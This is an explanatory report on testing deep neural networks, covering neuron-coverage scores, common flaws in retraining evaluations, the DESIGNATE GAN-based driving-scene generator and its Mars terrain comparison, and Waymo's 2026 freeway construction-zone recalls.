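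The score also depends on how many neurons are used. For another MNIST classifier, it was 75% with 10% of the candidate neurons and 0.43% with half of them, because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

Missaoui and colleagues retrained several networks with images that strongly activated these neurons, and offer the results as evidence that the neurons matter for generalisation. They report that accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average. On MNIST, one classifier improved from 97.75% to 98.84%, while retraining with images chosen using random neurons lowered its accuracy to 91.69%. But they measured accuracy on ordinary held-out images, so the gains show better performance only on familiar data, not on shifted data. They also describe taking 6,000 retraining images from 40% of the MNIST test set, which would contain only 4,000, so either a figure is wrong or some images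 were used for both retraining and evaluation.

The score does respond to unusual inputs. Adding adversarial examples equal to 30% of the MNIST test set raised one score from 37% to about 51%. Using all of the ordinary test set instead of three quarters of it, a similar increase in size, raised the score by only two points. But unreadable images might also raise it, so a better test would check whether test sets with higher scores reveal more errors on valid, shifted images.

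### Flaws in common evaluations

Many studies judge a test generator by whether retraining on the failures it finds improves the network. Ghamizi and colleagues recommend this approach but found that researchers often omit the comparisons needed to interpret the results. They list ten such flaws and found at least three in each of the 30 papers they reviewed.

One flaw is ignoring the effect of extra training, which may improve a network whatever images it trains on. Ghamizi and colleagues took networks already trained on CIFAR-10, trained them for another 40 passes through the data and tested them on images with artificial corruptions, such as changed brightness. The table shows the results for a network without special protection against adversarial examples.

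| Additional training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Ordinary training images | 70.4% |
| Half replaced by adversarial examples | 73.9% |
| Half replaced by images with automatic colour and shape changes | 67.2% |
| Images chosen by neuron coverage | 62.9% |
| Images chosen by a surprise measure | 58.1% |
| Images chosen by the network's uncertainty | 62.3% |

Choosing images by neuron coverage appears to have raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but further training on ordinary images raised it by 12.9 points. In the five other networks, no test-guided method beat the best simpler method, though one matched it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because the test-guided runs apparently replaced half of the training images with a smaller selection.

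Another flaw is data leakage, where researchers generate retraining images from the same seeds they later use for evaluation. Seven of the nine papers that retrained a network did this. In an experiment with one network, leakage raised measured accuracy from 88% to 95.2%. Berend's retraining study had a related problem because it measured accuracy on other generated errors.

Ghamizi and colleagues also checked whether measures that testers use to select inputs can predict where a network will fail. They divided 1,000 ordinary images into 40 groups and compared each group's score with the network's accuracy on that group, then did the same with corrupted images. A useful measure should be high where accuracy is low, which gives a correlation near −1. For one surprise measure, the correlations across six networks ranged from −0.79 to −0.93 on ordinary images, but from −0.04 to −0.40 on corrupted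 images. A measure that predicts failures on familiar images may therefore be of little help on unfamiliar ones.

Test results can be useful even without retraining. A developer who learns that a network misreads 30% of thick, slanted zeros can send such images to a person to read or delay the release, even if nobody yet knows how to fix the network. For this purpose, it matters most whether the generated failures match failures on real inputs.

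### Driving scenes from a simulator and a GAN

DESIGNATE is a test generator designed to make simulated scenes more realistic. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, used it to test a network that labels every pixel of a street picture as road, car, building and so on. It works as follows:

1. A search algorithm chooses where to place a car in a simulated town and which way it faces.
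2. The simulator produces a map of the view from the car, with the correct label for each pixel.
3. A GAN turns the map into a realistic picture. The GAN learned from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of European streets that was also the tested network's training data.
4. The network labels the picture, and DESIGNATE compares its answer with the map.
5. The search keeps scenes that the network labels badly and that differ from those already found.

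The score for cars is the number of car pixels the network finds, divided by the number of pixels labelled as car in the map, the network's answer or both. If the map has 1,000 car pixels, and the network finds 800 of them and wrongly labels 200 other pixels as car, the score is 800/1,200, or 0.67.

The map supplies the expected answer without human labelling, but this works only if the GAN draws the cars where the map shows them. The GAN sometimes leaves a car out, so DESIGNATE also runs the network on the simulator's own picture to detect such errors. The network learned from photographs, so it normally does better on the realistic version. If it scores more than 0.1 higher on the simulator's picture, DESIGNATE attributes the gap to a GAN error and discards the scene.

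This filter may discard a real failure, in which the GAN drew the car but the network missed it against a realistic background. It may also keep a picture with a missing car if the network did badly on the simulator's version too. The network scored zero on about a quarter of the pictures that DESIGNATE kept. It must have scored at most about 0.1 on the simulator's versions of these, so the filter provides no evidence that the GAN drew their cars, and a person has to check the pictures.

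The median score was 0.77 on DESIGNATE's pictures and 0.85 on pictures of randomly chosen scenes, so the search found harder pictures. The search selected its pictures for their low scores, so the zero scores do not mean that the network misses every car in a quarter of real street scenes.

Two other generators in the study produced failures that were invalid or probably unimportant. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs. The network's median score was at least 0.80 on TACTIC's sunny and night-time pictures, but only 0.10 in rain and daytime snow. Attaoui and colleagues found that the rain and daytime snow pictures were unrealistic and had no visible cars, so the expected answers were wrong. DeepJanus mostly found failures on distant cars that covered only a few pixels, which Attaoui and colleagues consider unlikely to affect driving. When they added the GAN to DeepJanus, those distant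 cars disappeared from the pictures, probably because the GAN's training photographs contained no cars that small.

Retraining the network with DESIGNATE's pictures improved its accuracy by eight percentage points, more than retraining with pictures from the competing generators did. The results of Ghamizi and colleagues suggest comparing such a gain with the gain from the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs.

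### Do generated failures predict real ones?

Attaoui and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulator tests and real-world tests gave different estimates of reliability. They also tested a network that identifies rocks, sand and other terrain on Mars, using a simulator they built. The table uses their figures to roughly compare scores on real pictures with scores on randomly generated ones, which no search had selected for difficulty. The street scores are for cars, and the Mars scores are averages over all types of terrain.

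| Pictures | Average | Lowest quarter, up to | Highest quarter, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets, real | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Streets, generated | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Mars, real | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Mars, generated | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The street scores are similar for the real and generated pictures, which is encouraging, although the network could be failing for different reasons in the two sets. The Mars scores differ. The network failed almost completely on a quarter of the real pictures, but 95% of the generated ones scored above 0.24. The generator seldom reproduces whatever makes those real pictures so hard, so a tester who relied on it would have been too optimistic about this network.

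Without the GAN, the Mars simulator instead made the network look worse than it was. The search found pictures with a median score of only 0.32, compared with 0.49 with the GAN. Attaoui and colleagues attribute the lower scores to unrealistic pictures. A generator can therefore make a network look better or worse than it is, and you can't tell which from the number of failures.

Similar average error rates on generated and real pictures are weak evidence that generated tests can predict real failures. A stronger study would measure error rates for each condition, such as rain, dusk or partly hidden cars, in both generated and newly collected pictures. If the network does worst in the same conditions in both sets, testers can use generated pictures to decide where to look for problems. A study could also test several networks and check whether those that fail least on generated pictures also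 make the fewest errors on collected ones. The collected pictures have to come from new places or cameras, because held-out pictures from the original source would mostly measure performance on familiar inputs.

When a network fails on collected pictures, a generator can't have caused the failure. But pictures of rare events are slow to collect, and they still need labels. Generated pictures let a tester change one condition at a time. If a network finds a car in a generated scene at noon but misses the same car at dusk, the lighting is the likely cause, whereas two photographs from different days differ in many ways.

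### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, issued a recall in June 2026 after its cars had driven into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed. Waymo paused its freeway service, made changes and gradually resumed service from late July.

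It happened again in the autumn. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

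These incidents clearly meet most of the conditions for a meaningful failure, because the closures were real, the cars should have stayed out, and no generator was involved. But they don't show which part of the system failed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which could mean that a network missed the cones, a map was out of date, or planning software treated the lane as open.

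Generated tests could help separate these possibilities. A tester could vary the number, spacing and lighting of the cones in simulated closures and check whether the vision network detects them. If it always does, the fault may lie elsewhere, so passes on such a test would not show that the whole car is safe near a closure. The tester would need a generator that can draw closures. DESIGNATE's street search couldn't have found this problem because it changed only the car's position and direction, not the road layout.

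Wilkins reports at least eight entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many closures the cars encountered and avoided. Waymo's crash record doesn't provide that number. Over about 50 million miles, its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions, so they add nothing to its crash rate. A car can therefore be much safer than a human driver on average and still handle one rare situation badly.

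A low rate can also mean frequent incidents in a large fleet. Suppose, with invented figures, that one freeway trip in 1,000 meets a closure and that a car enters 5% of the closures it meets. A car then enters a closure on one trip in 20,000, but a fleet making 10,000 freeway trips a day would have an incident every two days on average.

Freeway closures were foreseeable, especially after the incidents in May, but they are rare enough that a test set weighted by ordinary driving would contain few of them. To be 95% confident that the cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, a developer needs to test about 300 independent closures without a single entry. Replaying the known incidents is useful for checking a repair, but if the developer also used them to design the repair, passing them is weak evidence that the cars will handle new closures.

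Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem. Wilkins reports that three cars entered a coned-off closure a few days after the update, while the state's account in Sataua dates an incident involving three cars to the day before. If these were separate incidents and the later cars had the new software, the update did not solve the problem. If both accounts describe the same incident and the earlier date is right, that incident can't show whether the update worked.
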